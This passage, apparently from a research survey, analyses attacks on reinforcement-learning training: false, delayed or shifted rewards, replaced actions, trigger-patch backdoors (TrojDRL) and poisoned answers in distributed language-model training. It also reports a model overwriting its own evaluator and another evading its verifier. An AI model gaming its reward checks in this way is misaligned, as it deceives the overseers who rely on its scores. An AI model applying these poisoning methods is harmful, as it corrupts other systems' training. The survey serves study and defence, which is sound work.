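Here $\bar r$ is the false reward, $\bar Q$ the Q-value that the attacker wants the victim to learn, and $\delta_{s,a}$ the probability of replacing the next state. A larger ρ makes the attacker rely more on false rewards and less on false states. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, so they estimate the effect of each adjustment from the samples that pass between the simulator and the victim.

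In the test, an agent had to cross a small maze by the shortest path, and the attacker wanted it to go through squares that carry a penalty. Over five repetitions, the agent learned the target path with the margin of 1.0 that the attacker had set. The victim used tabular Q-learning, however, so the result provides little evidence about neural networks. The simulator also returned a sample for every action in every square at each iteration, so the agent could never learn to avoid the penalised actions and thereby reduce the tampering needed, as happened in the attack by Xu and colleagues. The environment is also not completely unknown to the attacker, who has to know which squares can follow each move.

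Two studies from 2026 test attacks on a SAC agent that controls a simulated radio transmitter and a reflecting surface, with the data rate as its reward. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, the attacker flips or shrinks the reward whenever the agent's performance passes a threshold. Higher thresholds made the attack less harmful because it struck less often. With a threshold of 1.8, shrinking the rewards suppressed learning more than flipping them did, possibly because flipping quickly pushed the agent back below the threshold, which switched the attack off.

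The paper describes the trigger both as the agent's estimated Q-value and as its average recent reward. An attacker on the link would be able to see only the average reward.

*When Critics Disagree* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) presents a later attack that requires access to the learner's internal values. SAC trains two networks, called critics, that each estimate the Q-value. The attacker can change the reward when the gap between the two estimates is among the largest 25% of the last 200 gaps. In one comparison, the attacker subtracted 1.5 from the reward in half of those steps, or about 12.5% of all steps. This lowered the data rate more than subtracting from every second reward.

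They conclude that uncertain moments are the best ones to attack, but the regular attack was a weak comparison. Subtracting 1.5 from every second reward amounts, on average, to lowering all rewards by 0.75, which leaves the best policy unchanged in a task without an end. An earlier attack, which tampers with rewards when the agent explores a lot, was a better comparison. It also did less damage than attacking at uncertain moments, since exploration fades as training goes on.

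### False rewards for language models

Language models often learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An attacker between the verifier and the learner could swap these rewards. There appear to be no published experiments with such an attacker, but several teams have injected false rewards to imitate a faulty verifier, and a false reward has the same effect on the learner whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors.

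Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that receive a 1 and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that receive a 0. If the errors are otherwise random, they multiply the learning signal by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) models the verifier as a channel that corrupts the true reward at fixed rates. Flipping 40% of the rewards gives J = 0.2, so the signal is five times weaker but still in the correct direction. At 50% the signal vanishes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. The formula isn't reliable for every model, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

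Errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more harm. In a controlled arithmetic task, a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

An attacker on the link could imitate the "python" error by sending a reward of 1 for every answer containing that word. This would take a lot of tampering, because a model that has learned the trick gives wrong answers nearly every time, and each needs a false reward. Withholding rewards can take less tampering. When a verifier rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese, so the verifier then had few answers left to reject.

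Sometimes the model itself tampers with its reward. In another study in the survey, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reach different conclusions about how much error such training can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. The optimistic results come from random flips, while the pessimistic ones come from answer keys that contain the model's own typical mistakes, so that the same mistake is rewarded every time. Such keys lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. Tolerance also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*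 (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%.

Most deliberate attacks on language model training tamper with something other than rewards in transit to the learner. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* flips human preference labels in a stored dataset, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) plants a backdoor through the training data, and the attackers in *Hail to the Thief* (2025) share poisoned answers with other machines in a joint training run. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), the attacker runs the fine-tuning and designs the whole reward function. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls training with rule-based rewards essentially robust to false preference labels because such training uses no preference labels, but it assumes a trusted training pipeline,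 which is not the case when an attacker can change rewards in transit.

### Clipping, normalisation and other engineering choices

Many learners clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This weakens attacks that depend on a few large changes. In MountainCar, every original reward is −1, and Xu and colleagues subtracted 2.5 to make it −3.5. A learner that clips rewards to between −1 and 1 would still receive −1, so the penalty would have no effect. In CartPole, where the original reward is 1, the same clipping would reduce their penalty from 5 to 2, which might still be enough for the attack to work. These are calculations, not test results, because Xu and colleagues report no experiments with clipped rewards. An attacker could avoid the problem in MountainCar by raising the rewards for other actions, but would then have to tamper at almost every step.

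*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* includes a small example of an attack with an impossible reward. The attacker raised the goal's reward from 2 to 3, a value the agent had never seen in pretraining, and the agent settled in a place with a low reward. Clipping rewards at 2 would have undone the change. After further training against the attacker, the agent ignored the attack.

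Clipping doesn't stop false rewards that stay within the normal range. The defence in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* first clips rewards to between −2 and 2, which lets a flip from 1.5 to −1.5 through. A filter then discards any reward more than two standard deviations from the recent average. Over ten random seeds, the two steps together kept the data rate higher and steadier under the flipping attack. A stricter filter of one standard deviation also worked. The filter probably accounts for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't report a test against shrunken rewards, which would be harder to filter out because 0.9 in place of 1.5 may look like an ordinary low reward.

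Normalisation cancels a change that affects all rewards alike, but it offers little protection against selective changes. Tashman and Cherkaoui subtracted their penalties before the agent normalised its rewards, and the attack still worked. When rewards are normalised, large false rewards can also shrink the differences between honest ones. Suppose honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker subtracts 25 from 1% of them. The standard deviation rises to about 2.7, and dividing by it reduces the differences between the remaining honest rewards to 37% of their original size.

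GRPO, a common method for training language models, generates a group of answers to each question and normalises the rewards within the group. If all eight answers are correct, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If an attacker flips one reward to 0, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so training makes a correct answer less likely. Flipping all eight rewards would have no effect, because they would again be equal. This may partly explain why, in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

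Group normalisation can also interfere with defences. Some methods correct the learning signal for known error rates, and they have to do this after normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the correction.

GRPO and PPO usually also limit how far one update can change the probability of an answer. In a study that left this limit out, random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, and restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found, however, that when the answer keys were wrong, neither an adaptive version of the limit nor a method that skips groups with equal rewards did better than plain GRPO.

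### Comparing the attackers

The five studies of control tasks differ in what the attacker can see, how much they may change and what counts as success.

| Study | What the attacker sees or knows | Limits on tampering | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | States, actions and rewards | Number of altered steps, size of each change, total per run | Score of the best policy the agent ever had |
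| Xu and Singh | States, actions and rewards | Size of each change, total over training | Distance from the target actions during training |
| Li, Zhang and Wu | Samples, and which states can follow each action | None fixed, but the attacker seeks small changes | Lead of the target action in Q-value |
| *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* | The environment and the learning algorithm | A threshold that triggers the attack | Data rate |
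| Tashman and Cherkaoui | Rewards and the outputs of both critics | Size of each change, share of eligible steps | Data rate |

These differences mean the attacks cannot be ranked against each other. An attack that steers an agent to an expert policy would be a full success under Xu and Singh's measure but a complete failure under Xu and colleagues'. The term "black-box" also understates the help the attacker had, since Xu and Singh obtained their mediocre and expert target policies by training agents in the victim's environment.

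Simulated benchmarks work well for showing that false rewards cause damage, because researchers know the true score, can train with and without the attack, and can easily repeat both. But researchers simulate the attacker too, so the experiments measure what happens once false rewards reach the learner, not how hard it is to deliver them. The benchmarks also have no operator watching the results. Anyone who saw a Hopper agent stuck at a score of 23 would stop the training, so in practice the untargeted attack would probably waste time and computing power without putting a bad policy on a real robot. A target policy that scores well but misbehaves in one respect would be harder to notice.

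With language models, a benchmark can even hide the damage from false rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This may be because the test was already in the model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the apparent tolerance of false rewards may be partly due to what these models had learned before reinforcement learning began.

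## Experiments that tamper with timing, states or actions

An attacker on the link can do damage without forging rewards. In the video game Pong, agents whose rewards arrived a few steps late lost almost every point. An attacker who replaces actions can steer an agent to a target policy while every reward stays genuine. One who alters both states and rewards can plant a hidden response to a trigger. In distributed training of language models, where participants often compute the rewards themselves, attackers have supplied answers that earn a genuine reward but contain unwanted text.

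### Rewards that arrive late or out of order

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls the scheduler, the component that decides when a system's tasks run. In a self-driving car, for example, one task may compute the reward from camera images by checking how well the car keeps to its lane. If the attacker delays that task, the reward arrives late and the learner credits it to a later state and action.

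The attacker stores recent rewards and chooses which one to release at each step. In the reward-delay attack, the attacker may release rewards in any order or drop them, as long as none is more than eight steps late. In the reward-shifting attack, the learner checks time stamps and would notice a reward that arrived out of order, so the attacker can only drop rewards or delay them without changing their order.

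In both cases, Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the learner's memory, including its Q-function, but can't write to it. The attacker can therefore calculate how each stored reward would change the learner's Q-values before releasing one. A second Q-network, which the attacker trains alongside the victim, makes the choice. If the aim is just poor performance, this network receives the score

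$$\tilde R_t=-\sum_a\tilde\pi_{t+1}(s_t,a)\,Q_t(s_t,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the learner's current estimates, and $\tilde\pi_{t+1}$ is the probability of each action under the estimates the learner would have after training on the released reward. The score is high if the update would push the learner towards actions it now rates poorly. In a targeted attack, the score is 1 if the update moves the learner closer to the target action and −1 if it moves the learner away.

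The victims were deep Q-learning agents playing Pong and Breakout. Normal training worked well in both games. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and agents under the untargeted attack scored close to −21 in Pong and close to zero in Breakout. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps added very little damage. The attack also ruined agents that had already learned to play.

Much cruder attacks, which released stored rewards at random or delayed every reward by eight steps, prevented learning about as well. An attacker who only wants to spoil the training therefore doesn't need to read the learner's memory. The harm from a fixed delay is surprising, because Q-learning is meant to handle rewards that come long after the actions that earned them. Q-learning probably fails here because it relies on each reward depending on the current state and action. Once a point in Pong is over,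 the ball has left the screen, and the new image shows little of how the agent won or lost it.

The targeted attack was meant to make the learner keep the paddle still in states where a good player would move it. The trained attacker succeeded considerably more often than random releases or a fixed delay, and its success rate rose as training went on. A simple rule was also highly effective. It released the largest stored reward if the learner preferred the target action and the smallest if it didn't. Sarkar and colleagues show the success rates only in graphs, but Wu and colleagues, in their survey, give a figure of 75% of target states for what appears to be this attack. Sarkar and colleagues chose the target states using a Q-network they had first trained on the unaltered game, so the attacker in this test knew a good policy in advance.

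Using time stamps to guarantee the order of rewards hardly helped, because the learner still matched rewards with the wrong actions. Under the untargeted reward-shifting attack, agents scored close to −20 in Pong and far below normal in Breakout. In the targeted version, the trained attacker again did better than one that shifted rewards at random.

This kind of attack works only if the rewards differ. In MountainCar every reward is −1, so swapping them would change nothing. The simulator must also send the reward separately from the state. If it sends both in one message, an attacker who holds the message back only makes the learner wait.

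### Replacing the agent's actions

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who reads all the traffic between the learner and the simulator but changes only the learner's actions. The simulator returns the genuine reward and next state for the changed action, but the learner records them under the action it originally chose. The attack is strictly black-box because the attacker starts with no knowledge of the task or the learning algorithm.

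The agent with two actions gets a reward of 1 from A and 0.8 from B, and the attacker wants it to choose B. If the attacker replaced A with B, both actions would look equally good to the agent. The attacker could instead swap the two every time, and the agent would learn to choose B. But the attacker would then have to tamper in nearly every round, and the simulator would still execute A, so the agent would lose no reward.

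Now add an action C with a reward of 0.2. If the attacker sends C whenever the agent picks A, then A appears to give 0.2 and the agent settles on B. The method therefore requires a worse action than the target action in every state. (The combined attack of Rangi and colleagues avoids this requirement by changing rewards too.)

An attacker who doesn't know which action is worst has to find out during the attack. Liu and Lai's method, LCB-H, leaves the agent's action alone if it is the target action. Otherwise, the attacker usually replaces it with the target action, but with probability $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, they replace it with the action that could plausibly be the worst. To choose that action, they estimate each action's value from past samples, subtract a margin for uncertainty that is larger for actions they have rarely tried, and take the lowest result.

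Sending the target action most of the time gives the attacker enough runs under the target policy to estimate these values reliably, but it also weakens the attack. In a task of ten steps with this choice at each step, when the learner picks A, the attacker would send B nine times out of ten and C once. A would appear to give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, only 0.06 less than B, so the learner takes longer to stop choosing A.

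With probability at least $1-4p$, the number of replaced actions is at most $N_1+N_2$, where

$$N_1=\frac{H}{\Delta_{\min}}\Big(\mathcal R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\mathcal R(T)\,\ln(1/p)}\Big),\qquad N_2=\frac{307\,H^4SA}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\,\ln\frac{2SAT}{p}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest lead, across all states, that the target action has over the worst action. $\mathcal R(T)$ bounds the learner's regret. This regret is measured against the best policy for each run because the attacker's choice of replacements can change from run to run. If it grows logarithmically with $T$, so does the attack cost.

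Liu and Lai tested the attack on a ring of ten positions with five possible moves, using three learners with regret guarantees. Across a billion runs of ten steps each, the number of replaced actions grew roughly with the logarithm of $T$ and nearly matched the number that an attacker who knew the task needed. A second test, on a small grid where the target policy avoided a rewarding shortcut, gave similar results.

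These measurements are better evidence than the theorem is that the attack replaces few actions. Average rewards on the ring lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.6. The term $N_2$ therefore comes to more than 12 billion replaced actions, although the whole experiment has only 10 billion steps. The experiments cover only learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. Liu and Lai expect the idea to work with neural networks, but they did not test it.

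### False readings from a computer network

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), Han, Hubczenko and colleagues trained agents to defend an emulated network of 100 machines. An intruder spreads from machine to machine towards a critical server. The agent sees one bit for each machine, showing whether it is compromised, and one bit for each of the 172 connections. The agent can isolate a machine, reconnect it, move the critical server or do nothing.

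The intruder also tampers with training by reporting healthy machines as compromised and compromised ones as healthy. They have no access to the agent's model and know only part of the network, 34 machines in one set-up and 51 in the other. They therefore train a substitute agent on that part, use it to guess the best next action, and choose the false readings that make this action look worst. At each step, they can add at most two false alarms and hide at most two compromised machines, all from a short list.

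Without tampering, the best policies saved 92 machines in the first set-up and 82 in the second. Under the strongest attack, with 51 visible machines, the agents lost the critical server in almost every experiment. The attack worked against two learning algorithms even though the substitute used only one of them, so keeping the defender's algorithm secret would not have stopped it.

More false readings per step did not always do more harm. When the attacker could raise false alarms on only six machines, one false reading of each kind per step did more harm than two. Han and colleagues explain that the attack probably lasted longer with fewer false readings per step, so the attacker altered more training steps.

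In this task, a false state can also produce a false reward, because the reward depends partly on how many machines have just been compromised. The same would apply to simulators that return only states, such as MuJoCo.

### Planting a hidden response

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) combined false states with false rewards to plant backdoors in agents that play Atari games. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the image. The agent was supposed to play normally without the patch and take a fixed target action whenever the patch appeared.

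The attacker alters only what passes between the agent and the game, and adds the patch to the image at regular intervals during training. The weaker of two attackers then reports a reward of 1 if the agent chose the target action and −1 otherwise. The stronger attacker also replaces the agent's action, using the target action half the time and another action the other half, so the learner sees both outcomes even if it would not have tried the target action. The false rewards fall within the learner's normal range of −1 to 1, so clipping would not remove them.

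Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%). Across six games, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. The table shows the average number of states the Breakout agent passed through before losing a life.

| Training | Patch present | Patch absent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 723 | 613 |
| Weaker attacker, one target action | 26 | 621 |
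| Stronger attacker, one target action | 24 | 660 |
| Random actions rewarded | 20 | 741 |

The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so an attacked agent typically lost a life soon after the patch appeared. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between games, and an operator who tested the agent without the patch would have little reason to suspect an attack. The weaker attacker, which had no control over the outgoing actions, did almost as much damage as the stronger one.

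So few samples were probably enough because the patch never appears in an unaltered game, so no true reward contradicts the false ones. When an attacker falsifies rewards in ordinary states, the learner also receives true rewards from those same states. The attack in the last row, which rewards random actions instead of a single target action, required more altered states, and so did smaller patches.

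Later attacks need fewer samples or work on physical machines. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes BadRL, an attack that saves effort by altering only the states that matter most to the policy. The paper's own attack uses printable triggers and worked on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, although the attacker could alter only part of the robot's input. Rathbun and colleagues showed that a trigger can also come from the simulator itself, and in *Backdoors in RLVR* it comes from stored training data.

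### Poisoned answers in distributed language-model training

Several machines can share the work of training a language model by generating answers to questions and exchanging them. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) found that models that exchanged answers reached higher rewards than models that trained alone. In the arrangement that *Hail to the Thief* attacks, each participant checks the answers it receives and computes the rewards itself, so no rewards are sent between machines for an attacker to change. Instead, a malicious participant sends answers that earn the full reward but contain something unwanted.

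This works because GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. If the final result is correct, training reinforces the unwanted words along with the useful ones. Suppose that a share $x$ of the answers to a question is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, while all the honest answers earn 0. Each poisoned answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, and their combined influence is proportional to

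$$x\sqrt{\frac{1-x}{x}}=\sqrt{x(1-x)}$$

With 3 poisoned answers out of 12, each has an advantage of 1.73 and their combined influence is 0.43. The maximum is 0.5, which the attacker would reach by poisoning half the answers. If the honest answers are also correct, the influence drops to zero. The attack is therefore most effective early in training, when the honest models still make many mistakes.

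The main experiments used four models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them malicious, and repeated each attack with five random seeds. Each batch had 32 questions, with 12 answers per question. The table gives the effect on the honest models within 100 training iterations.

| What the malicious answers contained | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% success after about 40 iterations |
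| "2 + 2 = 5" or "2 × 2 = 5", with the correct final result | About 90% success |
| Program code that loads the attacker's library | Just over 50% success |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than twice as long |

The arithmetic attack also lowered accuracy. The attacker's answers ended with the correct result, but an honest model that had learned the false sum carried it through the calculation and got the answer wrong. The code attack was less successful partly because many problems did not require any of the library's functions.

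In two of the attacks, the malicious participant did as well without the answer key as with it, by generating several solutions and taking the most common result as correct. How much of the training the attacker has to supply depends on who chooses the questions. If all participants answer the same questions, the attack fails when the malicious share is very low. If participants choose their own, the attacker supplies every answer to its questions and can include gibberish answers to give the poisoned ones a high advantage. In that setup, the arithmetic attack lost little of its effect at lower malicious shares.

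The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer, so the results may not carry over fully to much larger or better-trained models. The figures in the table apply only if nobody checks where answers come from. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a distributed training project with untrusted participants, validators check that each participant ran the model faithfully. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a cryptographic check that answers come from the right version of the model. Such checks target handwritten answers more than needlessly long ones, because the attacker got the long ones from the model itself by querying it 80 times per question and keeping the longest correct answer.

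A participant who holds part of the model can attack it without tampering with answers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during training that split the model between machines. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

### What each field offers compared with the reward

Because a reward is a single number, an attacker who can set it freely can make an action look good or bad without a model of the simulated world. Changing only the reward's timing is even easier, because the attacker doesn't have to invent a value and the rewards would still pass a range check. However, this attacker can use only rewards that the agent has recently earned. In the experiments, changing their timing was enough to ruin training, but steering the agent to a chosen action required more information about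 the learner and the task.

An action may also be a single number, such as the index of a move in a game. Replacing it gives the attacker less control than replacing the reward, since the simulator still determines the reward and next state. Because these are all genuine, a defender would have to compare the actions the agent chose with those the simulator executed to detect the attack.

States are usually the hardest to falsify convincingly. A raw Atari image contains 100,800 numbers, although TrojDRL's patch covered only nine pixels. States were easier to falsify in the network-defence task because each machine's status was a single bit. Han and colleagues also tried altering a small share of the rewards in that task, such as 5%, and found false states more effective. They give no figures for this comparison, and an attacker who altered more of the rewards might have done better. The clearest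 advantage of changing states is that the attacker can plant a hidden trigger, because false rewards alone can't teach an agent to respond to something it never sees.

Forging a shared answer takes more work than forging a reward, because the answer has to pass an honest check. But a forged answer can teach a model particular words, false arithmetic or a call to the attacker's code. An attacker who could only change rewards would have to wait for the model to produce these by itself.

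## Threat models compared: what an attacker must know on the link and in the simulator

An attacker on the link between the simulator and the learner can spoil training without knowing how the simulator works, as Li and colleagues say. But their attack also reads the learner's policy, which is never sent over the link. Someone who writes a simulator can plant a dangerous behaviour in an agent without knowing the agent's task or seeing any rewards. If the learner computes the rewards itself, the attacker on the link may need more knowledge than the one in the simulator.

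### The argument for the link

In an appendix, Li and colleagues consider an intruder who has already got into the learning system and could corrupt any part of it. They reason that taking over the simulator requires knowing how it is built and how it operates, while a sampling attack requires only the trajectories and the current policy. They conclude that the sampling attack needs less knowledge and is lighter and stealthier. They did not attack a simulator in any of their experiments, so this comparison is untested.

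An attacker's prior knowledge, access and power are separate things. Prior knowledge is what the attacker must know before the attack starts, such as the rules of the simulated world. Access is what they can read and change during training, and power is what they can make the learner do. An attacker can often make up for having less of one with more of another. For example, an attacker who doesn't know the rewards can observe them for a while. An attacker who only wants training to fail also needs less knowledge than one who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy.

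Li and colleagues assume the attacker has access. In their scenario, malware enters the system hidden in a neural network, studies the traffic between the simulator and the sampler, and adapts the attack to it. The attacker therefore has to learn how one component, the link, operates well enough to find the rewards in the messages and, in meta reinforcement learning, to work out which belong to an inner batch and which to an outer one. That is probably easier than altering a physics engine without breaking it, but it still requires knowledge of the system.

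### A black-box attack that reads the policy

Li and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. But to adjust δ, the attacker multiplies two policy gradients, and computing either one requires the policy's parameters and structure. The learner sends the policy's actions over the link but not its parameters or structure, so the attacker needs to read the learner's memory as well as the messages.

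In a footnote, Li and colleagues note that the border between white-box and black-box varies, and that they follow a 2021 study of attacks on the training environment. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes that study and describes two black-box settings. (This is a different Xu from the one behind the Hopper experiments.) In the first, the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm but can read the policy, as in the attack by Li and colleagues. In the second, which Xu considers more realistic, the attacker sees only what the agent does.

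The attacker also needs to know something about the learning algorithm. The calculation assumes that the learner adapts by taking a gradient step, so the attacker must know the step size or read the policy before and after the step. Some learners, such as Q-learning, collect samples with one policy while improving another. Li and colleagues concede that the samples alone may not show the attacker how well the attack is working on such a learner, and they suggest also giving the attacker information about how the two policies differ.

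A cruder version of the attack could work without knowledge of the policy. Since δ is a single number, the attacker could use 0.9 in half of the tasks and 1.1 in the other half, compare the returns after adaptation, and move δ towards the value with the lower returns. This would take more samples, because differences between the tasks would add noise to the comparison, and Li and colleagues did not test it. They point out that reversing the rewards (δ = −1) is enough for the outer batch, so the attacker has nothing to search for. The same reversal would ruin an ordinary learner, and the attacker would not have to know the task, the policy or the algorithm.

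### Learning the task from the traffic

Forcing a particular policy on a learner is harder because the attacker has to know how far to lower the reward for each departure from that policy. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack called U2, in which the attacker starts without this knowledge and gathers it by reading the states, actions and true rewards on the link. The attacker changes only the rewards and never sees the learner's policy.

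The victims are a sequence of learners that train one after another in the same environment, for example the driving agents of a fleet of cars. The attacker uses the first few to explore, replacing every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, so that no action is better than any other. A learner with a performance guarantee then has to keep trying every action, because it might otherwise miss one with a slightly higher reward. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and next states. Learners that are better at finding good policies are guaranteed to provide more of this data.

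Once the estimates are precise enough, the attacker forces the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ on the remaining learners. If they knew the task fully, they would lower the reward for a non-target action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\left[Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)-V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s,a)}\right]^+$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ measures how often an agent visits $s$ if it departs from the target policy only in $s$, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The first two terms cancel whatever the agent gains by departing. The last term adds a margin, which must be larger in rarely visited states to change the overall return by the same amount.

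In U2, the attacker uses the same formula but assumes the worst case that fits the data. Suppose the data show that the reward for action A is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the reward for B is between 0.7 and 0.9. To be sure that B looks better, the attacker must subtract more than 0.4 from A's reward. If they knew that the true rewards were 1 and 0.8, subtracting anything over 0.2 would be enough.

The paper averages the attack cost over all steps, with λ as the penalty for each step off the target policy. If each learner departs from the target in at most $N$ of its $T$ steps, and $\|\Delta^*\|$ is the largest change, the white-box attack costs at most $(\|\Delta^*\|+\lambda)N/T$. For U2, the bound is

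$$(\|\Delta^*\|+\lambda+m)\frac{N}{T}+\frac{k_0}{L}\,c$$

where $m$ is the extra cost per departure that the attacker accepts for working with estimates, $L$ is the number of learners, $k_0$ is the number that exploration may use up, and $c$ limits the cost of an exploration step.

Suppose the largest reward change is 0.5, λ is 1, $m$ is 0.1, and learners depart from the target in 1% of their steps. The white-box attack then costs at most 0.015 per step, and the U2 attack on the learners left after exploration costs at most 0.016. If exploration uses 50 of 1,000 learners at a cost of 1 per step, it adds 0.05, more than three times the cost of the white-box attack. With 100,000 learners it would add only about 0.0005, because the number needed for exploration grows very slowly with the total. U2's cost is therefore close to that of the white-box attack only when the population is very large.

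The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose a task has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards that span a range of 1 with noise of the same size. With 1,000 learners, $m$ = 0.1 and an accepted 10% probability that the estimates fail, the stopping rule requires the attacker to see every action in every state at least 1.4 billion times. With $m$ = 1, the minimum falls to 14 million. An attacker who stopped earlier might still succeed, but the proof would no longer cover the attack, and the paper has no experiments showing how much data is enough in practice.

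Even in U2, the attacker must know the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise level of the rewards. The proof also assumes that every policy has some chance of visiting every state, which excludes a corridor where each run starts at one end and the agent can stay there forever.

An attacker who has already watched many learners train normally can skip the coin flips and use those observations. This is harder to notice than an exploration stage, in which the agents learn nothing useful. However, a normally trained agent soon stops trying actions it considers bad, so the attacker may have few observations of the actions they want to promote.

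*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists U2 among five attacks in which the attacker has to learn from interaction. A newer one, by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, needs only one victim and keeps every false reward between 0 and 1. The attacker first changes the rewards for the target actions until the learner finds that the target policy looks best. The attack avoids the need for many victims by assuming that the learner builds a model of the environment and explores optimistically. Its guarantee covers only such learners, and only the part of the task that the attacker has estimated reliably.

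### Changing the simulator's settings

Xu takes almost the opposite view from Li and colleagues and regards access to rewards as the more demanding assumption. Xu reasons that a robot may compute its rewards from built-in sensors that an attacker can't reach, while outsiders may well be able to change the friction, slope or wind in the training environment. Like an ordinary user, an attacker can change these settings without understanding the simulator's code.

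The 2021 attack, transferable environment poisoning, requires a lot of knowledge about the simulated world. In the tests, an agent crosses a small grid of hills, and its chance of moving to a neighbouring square depends on the difference in height. The attacker changes the heights at intervals to make a chosen path the best. The attacker knows the exact transition probabilities, how the heights affect them, and how often the agent visits each state.

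By the end of training, the agent chose the attacker's action in nearly 100% of the target states, compared with about 40% for the adaptive attack from *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, or 85% if that attacker could also freeze parts of the victim's Q-table. Changing the terrain can therefore be very effective, but we can't tell from these figures which attack requires less tampering, because there is no common scale for changes to a hill and changes to a reward.

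The attacker needs much less information about the learner. Xu trained the attack on a substitute agent and used it on victims with other learning algorithms, where it succeeded in at least 90% of the target states within 500 runs. In the strictest test, the attacker inferred the victim's policy from its behaviour, which worked about as well as reading the policy but more slowly. Wu and colleagues note that this kind of transfer between agents depends on how much the agents explore.

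Xu's later attack also doesn't require the attacker to know the simulated world's transition probabilities or how its settings affect them. The attacker can change the settings and watch states and actions. A neural network compresses each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the attacker adjusts the settings to bring the victim's numbers closer to those of the desired behaviour.

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft is meant to land between two flags. Every 80 runs, the attacker changed the strength and direction of the wind so that the spacecraft would learn to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead. One type of learner came close to the behaviour the attacker wanted after two changes and another after three, while a slower learner needed about ten. The measure of success is lenient because it uses the same compressed numbers that the attacker was trying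 to match.

The attacker makes up for the missing knowledge by practising. In a grid task, the attacker needed 300 to 800 rounds of practice, depending on how strongly Xu penalised changes to the terrain. Training took 23 hours on a graphics processor. The attacker also needs examples of the desired behaviour, which Xu obtained in LunarLander by training an agent with modified rewards. Li and colleagues' attacker has an advantage because it learns from the victim's own training and never has to run the simulator.

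### Rewriting finished runs on the learner's side

An attacker with access to the learner's stored data doesn't need to know the simulator either. *SleeperNets*, the 2024 attack by Rathbun and colleagues, plants a backdoor by tampering with whole trajectories, and the attacker doesn't control the agent's actions or know the rules of the task.

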